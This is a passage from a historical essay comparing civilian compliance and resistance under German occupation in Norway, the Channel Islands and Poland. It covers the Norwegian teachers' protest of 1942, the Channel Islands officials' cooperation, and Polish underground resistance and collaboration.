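Over the following week the Germans increased their demands again. According to Worm-Müller (1941), in *Riksrådsforhandlingene VI*, the Norwegian and German drafts differed on whether the king was suspended or deposed, and on who could appoint new members to the council. The Germans said members could vote for the Norwegian text but the German one would apply. Christensen had asked for written guarantees that the council would govern by Norwegian law without interference. The reply of 17 September made every guarantee conditional on the interests of the German Reich. The Germans then demanded that a follower of Quisling become minister of justice. On 18 September the presidium answered that the assurances were too vague to put to parliament and that it could not accept further changes to the council.

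Worm-Müller claimed that parliament had refused the deal, while critics remembered how much the negotiators had conceded. Both accounts are partly right. Most members rejected permanently deposing the king, and the presidium finally stopped at a clear limit, as Denmark's ministers did three years later. But the Norwegian leaders had been ready to accept the June terms, and parliament would probably have approved them if Germany had kept to them. Hitler's support for Quisling did more to save Norway from state collaboration than the firmness of its politicians. The official commission of inquiry set up in 1945 condemned the leaders' conduct.

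On 25 September Terboven announced on the radio that the monarchy was finished, and he dissolved every party except Nasjonal Samling. He appointed 13 ministers, nine of them from that party. He ridiculed the politicians who had negotiated with him, claiming they had been willing to give up king, government and constitution for the sake of their own material existence.

### How refusal grew

Terboven's announcement removed the main reason Norway's political leaders had for accommodating the Germans. Their parties were now banned, and the ministries belonged to the group they had made concessions to keep out. Ordinary Norwegians who wanted to obey a respectable native authority no longer had one, whereas the French had Pétain. In December 1940 the whole Supreme Court resigned when Terboven denied it the right to review his decrees. The Dutch Supreme Court, by contrast, had signed the Aryan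 declaration that autumn.

Nasjonal Samling also interfered in non-political professions and clubs. Athletes boycotted competitions after the party took over their federations. In May 1941, 43 organisations jointly protested to Terboven, and in June he dissolved several and arrested some of their leaders. Large numbers of teachers had already resigned from their association when the party tried to take control of it, and a secret leadership replaced it. Haakon Holmboe, a teacher in Hamar who became a local contact for the resistance, recalled that the party's pressure helped people to organise.

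Much of the early protest was symbolic. Pupils wore paper clips in their lapels as a sign of keeping together, then potatoes, which were small at first and larger each day. Holmboe thought these gestures would have come to nothing if the authorities had ignored them. The authorities banned them instead, which made each gesture an act of defiance. But people complied when the authorities ordered them to hand in their radio sets in September 1941.

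Norwegians, like the Amsterdam strikers of 1941, could refuse without expecting a quick liberation. Holmboe remembered discussions in autumn 1940 about how to preserve Norwegian ways if the occupation lasted 30 or 40 years.

### The teachers' campaign

On 1 February 1942 Terboven let Quisling form a government as minister president. Quisling wanted a corporate state on Mussolini's model, in which compulsory professional organisations would replace parties, and he began with the teachers. Within days he announced a new organisation to which all teachers automatically belonged, under the leader of his party's paramilitary force, the Hird. He also made service in a party youth movement compulsory for everyone between 10 and 18.

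*Tyranny Could Not Quell Them*, a 1958 pamphlet by the American Gene Sharp, is the fullest English account of what followed and relies mainly on Holmboe's memories. Secret leaders of the resistance met in Oslo on 11 and 12 February and drafted a short statement. A friend handed Holmboe the text in a matchbox at the railway station. The signer declared that his conscience did not allow him to help educate children along the lines of the party's youth service, and that he could not regard himself as a member of the new organisation. Every teacher was to copy and sign the statement and post it to the education department on 20 February.

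The identical wording and common date meant that each teacher could expect thousands of others to write too. One nervous man in the mountains telephoned Holmboe to check, although the line was probably tapped. Sharp estimates that between 8,000 and 10,000 of Norway's 12,000 teachers wrote, and Holmboe would have considered 4,000 a success.

The education department announced that it would treat the letters as resignations and closed the schools for a month "for lack of fuel". People all over the country offered firewood and began to ask why the schools had really closed. Tens of thousands of parents sent in their own protests. The Lutheran bishops resigned their state offices, and 150 university professors protested against the youth service.

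Over several days from 20 March, the police arrested about 1,000 male teachers. Many of the policemen were ordinary officers who did not belong to Quisling's party. The headmaster of one school was told by telephone that the police needed eight teachers. The staff chose them by age, health and family circumstances, and he rang back with the names.

The Germans took 687 of the prisoners to a camp at Jørstadmoen, near Lillehammer. Guards gave them very little food and made them crawl and run through deep snow for hours each day. Only 32 gave in. In April the Germans packed 499 men into a coastal steamer built for 100 and sent them on a 13-day voyage to Kirkenes, in the far north-east, close to the Soviet front. Another 147 followed. Teachers who were still free heard rumours that the Germans would shoot some of the prisoners, and some wanted to withdraw their protests. Holmboe's wife, also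 a teacher, told one of them that the prisoners' wives were willing to take the risk.

Most schools reopened on 8 April, and teachers told their classes that they did not belong to the new organisation. On 25 April the education department issued a circular that in effect ended the organisation's activities, and the organisation never came into being. Quisling publicly admitted that the teachers had wrecked his plans. The men at Kirkenes stayed months longer, unloading German supply ships. One died in an accident, and two others each lost an eye.

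### How reliable the numbers are

The accounts roughly agree on the size of the protest. Odini (2021), in *«Propaganda is rejected at school»*, gives 8,000 protesters, the lower end of Sharp's range, and Norwegian SciTech News' *When 1100 teachers defied Hitler and won* (2023) gives a number of teachers slightly above Sharp's 1,000 arrests. But Odini says that about 1,000 men were held at Kirkenes, while Sharp's counts for each shipload add up to 646. Sharp's figure is more convincing because he breaks it down by voyage and accounts for men left behind at other camps and in hospitals. The number of parents who wrote is much less certain. Sharp says that no reliable figure exists and guesses that somewhat less than a tenth of parents did.

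His explanation needs more caution than his figures. The pamphlet presents the campaign as a lesson for unarmed defence, and its publisher, *Peace News*, was a pacifist weekly where Sharp had been an assistant editor. According to PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, he was studying Gandhi at the city's university in those years and became a pioneer in research on non-violent action. He includes facts that weaken his case, such as the radio sets and the policemen, but he tells the story almost entirely from the teachers' side and says very little about why Terboven and Quisling decided to stop.

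### What Norwegians went on doing for Germany

According to Sharp, the Germans never had difficulty recruiting labour, even for fortifications. The Labour Party complained in its account that many men took jobs on German military sites in the spring of 1940, often without real need, while Norwegian soldiers were still fighting in the north. The Germans offered high piece rates just as the authorities were cutting ordinary wages. The teachers themselves debated whether to unload ammunition at Kirkenes, and decided to do it slowly. Norway also had the highest contributions per head in Klemann's figures.

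The arrests of Jews show the limits of Norwegian refusal most clearly. On 26 October 1942, six months after Quisling gave way to the teachers, Norwegian police and members of the Hird arrested Jewish men across the country. Church leaders protested to Quisling in a letter of 10 November. On 26 November the police and the Hird arrested the women and children, and in Oslo they took them by taxi to the harbour, where a German ship was waiting. The Germans deported more than 770 Jews from Norway, and fewer than 40 survived. More than half of the country's roughly 2,100 Jews escaped, most to Sweden, with the help of neighbours and resistance networks.

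The police did not refuse en masse before these arrests. The teachers had received a public order that applied to all of them, and they had several weeks to agree on an answer. The police received secret instructions for one morning's work, which required only a few hundred men. The teachers were also defending their own profession and their pupils, while the victims of the October arrests were a tiny minority. Policemen who refused later in the war faced a heavy penalty. In August 1943 the regime executed Gunnar Eilifsen, an Oslo police officer who had refused to send his men to fetch young women for compulsory labour.

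### When civil refusal works

The teachers defeated Quisling's plan without weapons in a country full of German troops, so organised refusal can succeed against a militarily dominant power. It worked partly because the regime needed something only the teachers could provide. Soldiers could close a school or ship a teacher to the Arctic, but they could not teach Norwegian children to admire Quisling, and the regime could not replace 8,000 teachers. An occupier that wants coal or an airfield can get it from far fewer willing or frightened people.

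The teachers were also well organised for a long dispute. Their old association had left a network of colleagues who trusted one another, and they had agreed two months earlier on which demands to refuse. Many had been paying 2 per cent of their income into a resistance fund. The prisoners' families received the equivalent of their salaries, and Holmboe believed that some of the money came from the government in London. Dutch civil servants who received the Aryan declaration in 1940 had none of this support.

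Germany lost very little by giving way. The new organisation was Quisling's project, and Terboven, who had tried to get rid of him in 1940, could let it fail without losing any ore or fortifications. But the Germans responded with violence when they saw a threat to production or security. When thousands of workers in Oslo went on strike over their milk ration in September 1941, Terboven declared a state of emergency and had two trade unionists shot, including Viggo Hansteen, the confederation's lawyer. On 30 April 1942, five days after the circular that ended the teachers' organisation, the Germans shot 18 young men who had been caught trying to reach England, in reprisal for the killing of two German policemen. They used the same kind of violence against the large Dutch strikes.

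German racial ideas also gave the teachers some protection. The Nazis regarded Norwegians as a Germanic people and hoped to win them over, and the guards at Jørstadmoen stopped short of killing. In Poland the occupiers had been murdering teachers since 1939. Holmboe told Sharp that he did not know what his colleagues would have done if the treatment had lasted two or three more days, or if the Germans had shot ten of them.

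## The Channel Islands: British subjects under occupation

The Channel Islands, self-governing dependencies of the British Crown, were the only part of the British Isles that Germany occupied. In the summer of 1940 the British government gave them up without a fight and told their officials to stay and administer them. The officials obeyed most German orders for five years, and islanders offered almost no armed resistance. Britain itself refused to make peace with Germany that summer, and its people held firm under the bombing that followed. This difference is hard to explain by national character, since both populations were British subjects.

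### How Britain gave up the islands

In mid-June 1940, the British government decided not to defend the islands, which were of little military use once German troops were approaching the French coast opposite. On 19 June, 15 days after Churchill told the House of Commons that Britain would never surrender, the Home Office wrote to the lieutenant-governors, the Crown's representatives in Jersey and Guernsey. It told them to leave with the British troops and hand their civil duties to the bailiffs, who presided over the islands' courts and parliaments. The Wiener Library's online exhibition *On British Soil* (2017) quotes the instruction that the bailiffs govern "in the interests of the inhabitants", with or without further orders from London. Like Dutch officials, whose government had given them almost the same instruction in 1937, the bailiffs had to decide for themselves when serving the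 Germans no longer served the inhabitants. Alexander Coutanche, the bailiff of Jersey, thought that administering the island under German orders would break his oath of allegiance, but his superiors told him to do it anyway.

The government sent ships for people who wanted to leave. Jersey's leaders advised people to stay, and most did. Guernsey sent away about 5,000 schoolchildren, many without their parents, and almost everyone left the small island of Alderney. Sir John Anderson, the home secretary, estimated in July that 25,000 of the 92,000 islanders had gone.

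The British did not tell the Germans that the islands were undefended. On 28 June German aircraft bombed the harbours of Jersey and Guernsey and killed 44 people. The Germans had mistaken lorries loaded with tomatoes in Guernsey for troop carriers. According to Jerripedia's *Hansard reports of Commons questions*, Anderson argued that an earlier announcement would have invited the Germans to seize the islands or attack the evacuation ships. Charles Ammon, an MP with relatives there, asked whether Britain had ever before given up territory without resistance and "left the people to their fate".

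On 30 June a German pilot landed at Guernsey's deserted airfield to test the defences. He found none, and a platoon of airmen flew in that evening. A police inspector met them with a letter from the bailiff, Victor Carey, explaining that the island had no armed forces. Jersey surrendered the next day.

### Soldiers, food and isolation

Jersey, the largest island, is about 14 kilometres long and 8 wide. It had no mountains or forests to hide in, and German-held France lay across the water. Hitler ordered the islands' fortification in 1941, and the journalist Madeleine Bunting (2015), in *The Nazi occupation of the Channel Islands*, calls them the most intensively fortified part of the western front. Most figures in the table come from home secretary Chuter Ede's statement to parliament in August 1945 (Hansard, 1945).

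| | Jersey | Guernsey |
|---|---|---|
| Population before the evacuation | about 50,000 | about 40,000 |
| People who left | about 10,000 | about 18,000 |
| People who stayed | 41,101 | 24,429 |
| Civilians per German soldier | three to four | two on average, at one time less than one |

The Los Angeles Times' *Nazi Occupation in WWII Haunts Islands Off Britain* reports that there were 37,000 German troops and 60,000 civilians on the islands by 1942. Ede's ratios imply an average of roughly 25,000 troops, so the higher number may be a peak or include construction workers. Either way, islanders could hardly avoid the Germans, who billeted thousands of soldiers in private houses.

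Britain sent would-be resisters no arms or agents, according to the University of Cambridge. Fearing reprisals, the government also advised the BBC not to broadcast programmes to the islands, although Norwegians and Dutch people could listen to their own governments from London.

The islands had never grown all their own food, and they had to buy flour, coal, seeds and clothing in France. Sanders found in *A New Chapter in Occupation History* that the buyers could not have managed without German support. The French state also paid most of the cost of the occupation until January 1944. After landing in Normandy that June, the Allies freed the nearby French coast but bypassed the islands, cutting them off from their supplies. *Denunciation in the German-Occupied Channel Islands, 1940–1945* (Smyth, 2020) cites 2,900 thefts of food logged by Guernsey's police in 1944. By the winter, soldiers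 and civilians were close to starvation, and from December a Red Cross ship brought food parcels every month. The garrison surrendered on 9 May 1945, a day after the war in Europe ended.

### Correct relations

The islands' parliaments had set up small executive bodies just before the invasion. Coutanche led Jersey's. In Guernsey, the attorney general, Ambrose Sherwill, led instead of Carey, who was 69. John Leale later succeeded Sherwill. The Germans let the parliaments and courts continue, but island laws needed their commander's approval, and the courts registered German orders as legislation.

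Ede later described the officials' duty as keeping "formal and correct relations with the enemy". Sherwill went further and wanted a "model occupation", in which both sides would observe the Hague Convention strictly and the islanders would avoid provoking the Germans. In late June 1940, before any Germans had landed, Leale said anyone who resisted would be the people's worst enemy. When British commandos raided Guernsey in July, Sherwill asked the British government to leave the islands in peace, because the raids could get civilians killed. But he also helped two British agents on Guernsey, and the Germans imprisoned him for it.

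Sanders thinks the occupation was relatively mild because the Germans regarded the islanders as their racial equals, as they did Norwegians, and that international law had little to do with it. Island officials could still sometimes appeal to the law. In August 1941 Edward Le Quesne, who ran Jersey's labour department, refused to supply workers for the airport because the work would help the enemy's forces. The Germans threatened to conscript men, and the firm that had built the airport did the job under protest. The officials could delay such demands and sometimes soften them, but they could not stop a German commander who insisted.

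### Lists, rewards and trials

The Germans issued their first anti-Jewish order in October 1940. The islands' courts registered it, and the police drew up lists of Jews. Eight more orders followed by August 1942, forcing the sale of Jewish businesses and imposing a curfew on Jews. About 30 Jews remained on the islands. In April 1942 the Germans deported three women from Guernsey who were later murdered at Auschwitz. Therese Steiner and Auguste Spitz were Austrians, and Marianne Grunfeld was a Pole who had not registered as a Jew. British law had prevented all three from leaving with the evacuees in 1940.

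Guernsey had recorded the names, nationalities and birthplaces of its foreign workers in logbooks since the 1930s. In *'You are requested to ascertain the nationality of Jews residing in Guernsey'*, the Cambridge archaeologist Gilly Carr calls these logbooks "objects of collaboration". According to the Frank Falla Archive, her website about islanders in Nazi prisons, Sherwill, Carey and the police chief, William Sculpher, promptly supplied every list the Germans asked for. They could have hidden the logbooks or claimed the lieutenant-governor had taken them to England. The records probably did help the Germans find Jews, because Guernsey had no lists of its British-born Jews and the Germans did not track them down. The officials could not have foreseen Auschwitz in 1940, but they knew they were identifying refugees to the government the refugees had fled.

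Later in 1942 Hitler ordered the deportation of residents born in Britain, in retaliation for the internment of Germans living in Iran. The Germans again relied on lists that the islands' administrations had supplied. They sent about 2,200 people to internment camps in Germany in 1942 and 1943. The first group, 1,194 people, spent seven weeks at Dorsten in a camp unfit for families. Three died there, including a four-month-old baby.

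Of Carey's acts, critics most often mention the reward he offered in 1941, when people across occupied Europe were painting the letter V for victory on walls. He promised £25, several weeks' wages, for information leading to the arrest of the painters in Guernsey. Sanders regards the offer as an open encouragement to denounce neighbours. He found nothing like it in Jersey, where official notices made clear which orders came from the Germans.

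In 1942 Carey also presided over the Royal Court when it convicted several Guernsey policemen of stealing food. A German court convicted them of the thefts too. The men went to Nazi prisons and camps, where a guard killed one of them. Carr argues that the Germans manipulated the Royal Court into reinforcing the German verdict. In 2020 the Privy Council in London refused to hear an appeal, and the families are still asking for an apology.

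Sanders concludes that Guernsey's government cooperated more than Jersey's. The Jersey Heritage Trust commissioned his history, and he admits that readers may suspect bias. But the historian A. D. Harvey also notes, in *A discreet collaboration* (Times Higher Education, 1995), that Guernsey did more to recruit labour for German military projects. Guernsey had more soldiers per civilian and housed the German high command, so its officials may have been under greater pressure. Carey's personality may also have mattered, and two islands are too few to separate these explanations. Sir Abraham Laine, a member of Guernsey's government and a former acting governor of Assam, opposed several of the measures it adopted, so his colleagues knew they had a choice.

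### Radios, newssheets and hidden prisoners

At the peak, 16,000 labourers worked on the islands for the Organisation Todt, the German construction agency. They included volunteers, conscripts and slave workers, and the Germans treated Jews and Soviet citizens worst. The *Lord Pickles Alderney expert review* estimates that between 641 and 1,027 prisoners and workers died on Alderney, where almost no islanders remained.

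Some islanders sheltered escaped workers. In 1942 Louisa Gould, a Jersey widow whose son had been killed in action, took in a Russian called Fyodor Burriy. She taught him English and went out with him in public for 18 months. The Germans arrested her in 1944 after someone denounced her, and she died in the Ravensbrück concentration camp. Burriy survived the war under a false name. Another Jersey woman, Dorothea Weber, hid Hedwig Bercu, a Jewish refugee. A German officer who later married Bercu supplied them with food.

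The most common act of defiance was listening to the BBC after the Germans confiscated radios in 1942. In Guernsey, the journalist Frank Falla and his colleagues ran a secret news service until the Germans caught most of them in 1944. In Jersey, the Germans broke up a group that spread the news from the parish of St Saviour. One member, the gardener Arthur Dimery, received a sentence of three months and two weeks. According to the Government of Jersey, the Germans sent him to the Neuengamme concentration camp after he served it, and he later died in an internment camp.

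Albert Lamy, a Guernsey policeman, estimated that denunciations led to half of the island's 64 radio convictions. Smyth argues that this was typical of occupied Europe. In one sample of Gestapo cases from Germany, 73 per cent of radio investigations began with a denunciation.

Carr (2018), in *Channel Islander Victims of Nazi Persecution*, estimates that the Germans imprisoned about 1,300 people, or 2 per cent of the population, and deported between 200 and 250 of them. Thirty-one islanders died in captivity, including the three Jewish women. The number imprisoned is substantial for islands with a reputation for passivity, but it is an imperfect measure of resistance because it includes people who stole food from the Germans. A crowded garrison with willing informers would also catch more offenders than soldiers spread thinly across a large country.

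The island governments regarded resisters as troublemakers who could bring reprisals on everyone. According to Carr, the Germans never executed an islander on the islands, but officials could not have known this in advance. The Germans may have held back partly because islanders hardly ever attacked their soldiers. Jersey did not put up a memorial to its dead until 1995, and Guernsey waited until 2015.

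### Why no official stood trial

Ede cleared the island administrations on 17 August 1945, eight days before they regained full control from the British army. He told the Commons that they had acted as a buffer and that any suggestion of unpatriotic collaboration was entirely without justification. He also said he was still waiting for some of the investigators' reports. The following week an MP, T. J. Brooks, asked for an independent public inquiry, and Ede referred him back to the statement.

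The cases were hard to prosecute. Island courts had no power to try people for treason or for aiding the enemy, so trials had to take place in Britain, and many accusations were based on hearsay. According to The Guardian, officials thought 20 cases deserved prosecution and sent 12 to the director of public prosecutions, who saw signs of "highly reprehensible and even possibly disloyal" conduct in a few of them. Ede told parliament the following year that the director had found insufficient grounds in all 12 (Hansard, 1946). A British court did convict John Lingshaw, a Channel Islander who was not an official, of aiding the enemy and sentenced him to five years.

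An official on trial could also have produced the letter of 19 June 1940 to show that he had stayed at his post on orders from London. The court might then have had to examine the British government's decision to abandon the islands. Some writers suspect that Britain dropped the matter to protect its image of united resistance. Harvey doubts that a government that had just won a world war would have been so nervous. The Crown knighted both bailiffs. Hazel Knowles Smith, whose history largely defends the island governments, nevertheless told the Jersey Evening Post that the lack of trials was a mistake, because trials might have ended the rumours.

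### Would England have behaved the same way?

Madeleine Bunting's *The Model Occupation* (1995) brought the dispute to a wide audience. She interviewed nearly 100 islanders and labour-camp survivors. According to Holt's *Our Dear Channel Islands*, she treated the occupation as a "laboratory" for how the mainland British might have acted under Nazi rule. Bunting told the Los Angeles Times that if Hitler had invaded England, "we would have behaved the same way". Many islanders were furious. Michael Ginns, president of Jersey's Occupation Society, replied that the issue had been coexistence and survival.

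Later historians accept much of her evidence but dispute her comparison. Carr points out that small, close-knit islands without experienced statesmen are a poor guide to a large urban country. Smyth (2022), in *‘Loathsome people’*, also rejects treating the islands as a stand-in for Britain. Sanders thinks islanders should accept the word "collaboration", but classes their case as submission to superior force, with some attempt to shield the population. He finds almost no collaborationism, since the islands had no fascist movement. The islands' leaders also did not try to remake society as Vichy did. Harvey explains that they belonged to a hereditary elite that wanted to change as little as possible.

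Bunting's critics are right that the islands cannot show what England would have done, because a German army would have had to fight its way across England, and the survivors would have had far more room to hide and organise. But her evidence shows that being British did not stop people from accommodating an occupier once their government had withdrawn its army and told their officials to carry on.

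The islanders in Britain provide a further comparison. Ede counted 10,000 Channel Islanders in the armed forces, from a population of less than 100,000. They are not a fair sample, because many were men of military age who had left to fight, but they came from the same families as the people who stayed. Bunting describes a soldier who returned with medals for fighting the Germans and found that his sister, at 17, had had a child by a German soldier.

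## Poland: an occupier that offered no terms

Channel Islanders who obeyed the Germans could usually expect to survive the war, but Poles who obeyed could be much less sure of it. Germany abolished the Polish state, killed many of the people who might have led it, and ignored the few politicians who offered to cooperate. Poles built one of the largest underground organisations in Europe and came to call their country a land without a Quisling. But many also worked in the German-run administration, and some helped to kill Jews, so historians still argue about how accurate the saying is.

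### What Germany wanted from Poland

Germany had wanted Poland as a junior partner. From October 1938 Ribbentrop, the German foreign minister, pressed Poland to give up its rights in the port of Danzig, allow a German road across its territory, and join the Anti-Comintern Pact. In return he offered to guarantee the border. Poland refused and in March 1939 accepted a British guarantee instead.

After the conquest, Hitler briefly considered leaving a small Polish state as part of a peace with Britain and France. Stalin opposed the idea, and Britain rejected Hitler's peace offer on 12 October 1939. The same day, Hitler signed the decree that made central Poland the General Government, under Hans Frank. Germany annexed the western provinces, home to about ten million people, and began expelling Poles and Jews to make room for German settlers. On 17 October Hitler told General Wilhelm Keitel that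 educated Poles must not become a ruling class again and that the General Government should supply labour.

SS units and a militia of local ethnic Germans had already begun the killing, working partly from lists compiled before the war. By the spring of 1940 they had shot tens of thousands of teachers, priests, landowners and officials in the annexed provinces, many of them in the forest of Piaśnica near the Baltic coast. On 6 November 1939 the SS summoned the professors of Kraków's university to a lecture and arrested 183 people. In May 1940 Frank told his police chiefs to kill the remaining Polish leaders while the world was watching the western front, and they shot about 3,500 people. In the same months the Soviet police shot some 22,000 Polish officers, policemen and officials.

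Some Poles still tried to bargain. Władysław Studnicki, a politician who had long favoured an alliance with Germany, told the Germans that murdering Poles would only make the exiled government and the resistance more popular. The Germans later imprisoned him. In an interview with *Krytyka Polityczna*, the historian Piotr Majewski says Studnicki completely failed to foresee that Germany would choose to exterminate the Polish elite. *Collaboration in a Land without a Quisling*, by the German historian Klaus-Peter Friedrich, describes a memorandum of July 1940 in which Polish nationalists in exile offered Germany cooperation against the Soviet Union. The German foreign ministry made no use of it, and the occupiers also turned away Polish fascists.

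### When obedience buys no safety

Deák writes that in northern and western Europe the Germans mainly used force in response to provocation, except against Jews, while in the east they used it unprovoked. In *Polish Society under German Occupation* (1979), a study of the General Government, the Polish-born sociologist Jan Gross examined what this meant for ordinary people. Germans rounded up people in the street for forced labour and shot hostages for other people's acts. Gross argued that a Pole who obeyed every order still could not count on being left alone, so disobeying added little to his risk.

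The argument depends on how much more dangerous resisting is than obeying. A danger that everybody faces, whether or not they resist, matters little to that decision. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one point is a 1% risk of death during the occupation. The imaginary person thinks resisting is worth 7 points, so he would accept up to 7 points of extra risk to do it.

| Illustrative numbers only | Orderly occupation with terms | Random terror, no terms | Random terror, no terms, no lawful way to live |
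|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death if he obeys | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Risk of death if he resists | 10 | 28 | 24 |
| Extra risk from resisting | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Value of the terms he would lose | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Full cost of resisting | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| What he does | Obeys | Obeys | Resists |

In the second column, terror kills 20 people in every 100 whether or not they resist. Resisting adds a 10 per cent risk of death for the other 80, or 8 more deaths, so random terror alone lowers the extra risk only from 10 in 100 to 8. The absence of terms makes a bigger difference, because the occupier has given this person nothing that it could take away, but the person still obeys.

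He changes his mind in the third column, where resisting carries a further risk of only 5 per cent, or 4 more deaths. Poland under Frank was closer to this case, because hardly anyone could live within the law. *Why the Poles Collaborated So Little* (Connelly, 2005) reports that the Germans themselves estimated that half the population needed the black market to get enough food to survive. A woman smuggling meat into Warsaw already risked a camp or worse, so also carrying underground newspapers added less to her danger than it would have to a Danish housewife's. The underground could also give its members false papers and warn them of arrests.

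The calculation leaves out the danger to other people. After the Home Army killed Franz Kutschera, the SS and police commander in Warsaw, on 1 February 1944, the Germans shot about 300 hostages. A resister who cared about his neighbours had to consider a danger to them much greater than the extra risk to himself. One more member also could not noticeably shorten the war, so the 7 points have to stand mostly for things like honour, anger and loyalty to friends.

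The countryside offers a rough test of Gross's argument. In the first years the Germans used less terror there, and farmers profited from selling food at black-market prices. In February and March 1940 more than 80,000 people from the General Government, mostly farm workers, volunteered for work in Germany. When compulsory deliveries became harder to meet, the Germans punished farmers who held back produce, sometimes with death. The writer Ferdynand Goetel thought this terror greatly improved the peasants' patriotism. This is what we would expect from Gross's argument, although Friedrich, who collected the evidence, may have made rural life sound too comfortable. Connelly cites a historian who counts 1,272,000 dead among villagers, without separating Jews from other Poles, and who quotes Home Army reports of a patriotic and defiant mood among peasants.

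Terror does not always produce resistance, however. Red Army soldiers and Soviet police treated Germans brutally in 1945, and hardly any Germans fought back. Deák notes that people often cite this terror to explain why the Germans submitted. Poles had a government in London and allies still fighting Germany, while Germans in 1945 had neither.

The Warsaw ghetto shows that whether people resist depends partly on what they think will happen if they obey. Between July and September 1942 the Germans deported more than 250,000 Jews from the ghetto to the Treblinka death camp, telling them that they were going to work in the east, and met little armed resistance. By April 1943 the remaining Jews knew that the trains went to a death camp. Several hundred fighters with pistols and home-made grenades then held out for nearly a month, although hardly any of them expected to win.

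### The underground state

The Polish government escaped through Romania, re-formed in France, then moved to London. It could not order civil servants to keep working under the Germans, because Germany had abolished the ministries. Instead it appointed a delegate in Warsaw, who ran secret departments for education, welfare, justice and information. The Germans allowed Poles in the General Government only primary and vocational schooling, so teachers held secondary and university classes in private flats. According to Connelly, Warsaw's official city administration, which worked for the Germans, also oversaw illegal schooling.

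The army of this state, known from February 1942 as the Home Army, had some 350,000 to 400,000 sworn members by the summer of 1944, though only a small part of them had weapons. It gathered intelligence for the Allies, sabotaged railways and prepared a general rising for when Germany collapsed. Until then its motto was "with our rifles at our feet", meaning at attention. In an exchange of letters in *Slavic Review*, Cienciala and Friedrich argued over this history, and Friedrich cited the motto as evidence that Polish resistance was passive most of the time. That is fair about combat, but running a secret school was also deliberate defiance, and the Germans sent people to camps for it.

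The underground also punished Poles who helped the Germans. *Collaboration in a Land without a Quisling* gives one Polish historian's estimates that underground courts dealt with about 5,000 cases, passed 3,500 death sentences and had 2,500 people executed. In October 1943 a Deutsche Bank official working in Poland noted that such sentences had to be taken into account. These executions changed the risks again, because a Pole who worked too eagerly for the Germans was now in danger from both sides.

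### The Warsaw rising

On 1 August 1944, with the Red Army approaching, the Home Army rose in Warsaw. Its commanders wanted to free the capital before the Soviets arrived. Stalin had just installed a rival, pro-Soviet committee in Lublin. Friedrich argues that this prompted the decision to rise and that the rising was politically aimed at Stalin. The commanders expected to fight for a few days, but the Soviet advance stopped at the Vistula and the Germans brought in reinforcements. In the first week of August, SS and police units shot tens of thousands of civilians in the district of Wola. The Home Army surrendered on 2 October.

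By most estimates, between 150,000 and 200,000 civilians and about 16,000 fighters died in the rising. The Germans expelled the survivors and blew up much of what was still standing. Warsaw's population fell from more than 1.4 million in early 1942, including the Jews in the ghetto, to 162,000 in January 1945.

The rising shows the limits of the claim that refusal adds little risk. Before August 1944 the Germans had executed about 30,000 of Warsaw's inhabitants, according to Friedrich. At least five times as many non-Jewish inhabitants died in the two months of the rising. Staying out of trouble had given people some safety, and most of the civilians who died had no part in the decision to give it up. Becoming a courier added only a little risk, but an open battle in a city of nearly a million people endangered everyone at once. The Germans already had harsh plans for Warsaw, though, and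 some of the commanders thought young fighters would have attacked without orders. Poles have argued since 1944 about whether the commanders were right to order the rising.

### Poles who worked for the Germans

Frank refused to have Polish ministers but needed Polish clerks to govern. Poles made up 73 per cent of the mayors in the General Government outside Galicia. The administration grew from 122,700 employees in early 1941 to 206,300 in mid-1943. Village heads had to make sure farmers delivered their quotas, and they helped find men for labour service. Their position was much like that of Dutch mayors, except that they had less to negotiate over and more to fear.

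In the autumn of 1939 the Germans ordered Polish policemen back to work and threatened those who stayed away. Poles called them the Blue Police, after their uniforms. There were 9,794 policemen on the same territory in August 1939, according to Connelly, and about 16,000 in 1943. They worked under German police commanders, searched travellers for black-market food and guarded the walls of ghettos. In Częstochowa in 1942 they made up about a quarter of the thousand or so men who drove Jews from the ghetto to the trains. Many were also in touch with the resistance, and Grabowski's *Przegląd dyskusji o kolaboracji na łamach „Slavic Review”* reports some estimates from Connelly's article that put the share at half. Those links did not necessarily help Jews, because a policeman could pass information to the Home Army and still hunt Jews in hiding.

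The labour service, or *Baudienst*, conscripted men aged 18 to 23 for seven months of construction work. From April 1942 a man who evaded it could face death. At its peak, in the spring of 1944, it had about 45,000 members. German officers used some of the conscripts to surround ghettos, search houses for hidden Jews and dig mass graves, and gave them vodka before and during the work. In November 1942 Adam Sapieha, the archbishop of Kraków, complained to Frank about the use of drunken youths to kill Jews. The conscripts had little choice about serving, but it is less clear how far they could avoid these operations, and some obtained exemptions.

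Nobody forced the blackmailers whom Poles called *szmalcownicy*, from a slang word for money. They looked for Jews living under false names and extorted money from them or handed them over. Neighbours could be more dangerous to a family in hiding than German patrols, who often couldn't tell a Jew from a Pole. The Germans punished sheltering a Jew with death, but thousands of Poles took the risk. Connelly cites Polish historians' estimate that non-Jews saved at most 40,000 of some three million Polish Jews.

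In some places Poles did the killing themselves. On 10 July 1941, in the town of Jedwabne, which the Germans had just taken from the Soviets, Polish inhabitants drove their Jewish neighbours into a barn and burned them alive. A Polish state investigation later concluded that at least 340 people had been killed, and that Germans had instigated the crime and Poles had carried it out. A Catholic resistance newspaper had already reported in May 1942 that people in several towns and villages had joined massacres voluntarily.

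Many more Poles gained by taking over Jewish shops, flats and furniture, and the trade that Jews had been forced to leave. Kazimierz Wyka, a literary critic who lived through the occupation near Kraków, wrote in 1945 that guilt and crime were the Germans', but "ours are the keys and the cashbox". Martin Dean, a historian of the Holocaust, pointed out that poverty as well as greed drove people to take these goods.

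Germany did offer terms to people who would stop being Polish. People registered as ethnic Germans received a special identity card and, in the General Government, 30 to 50 per cent more food. The number registered there rose from 70,000 in 1939 to 264,000 at the end of 1943. In Silesia and Pomerania, officials pressured large numbers of Poles to enrol, which made the men liable for service in the German army. Tens of thousands of these conscripts later deserted to the Polish forces in the west, so enrolment in those regions is weak evidence of loyalty. The increase in the General Government is better evidence that the terms attracted people.

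### Refusal or no offer?

*Slavic Review* published several historians on these questions in 2005. Friedrich argued that Poles cooperated more than they collectively remembered, especially before the German defeat at Stalingrad. He included the police, the labour service, registered ethnic Germans, parts of the clergy and much of the peasantry among those who cooperated. He quoted Bishop Czesław Kaczmarek of Kielce, who in 1940 warned Catholics in his diocese against people trying to draw the young into conspiracies.

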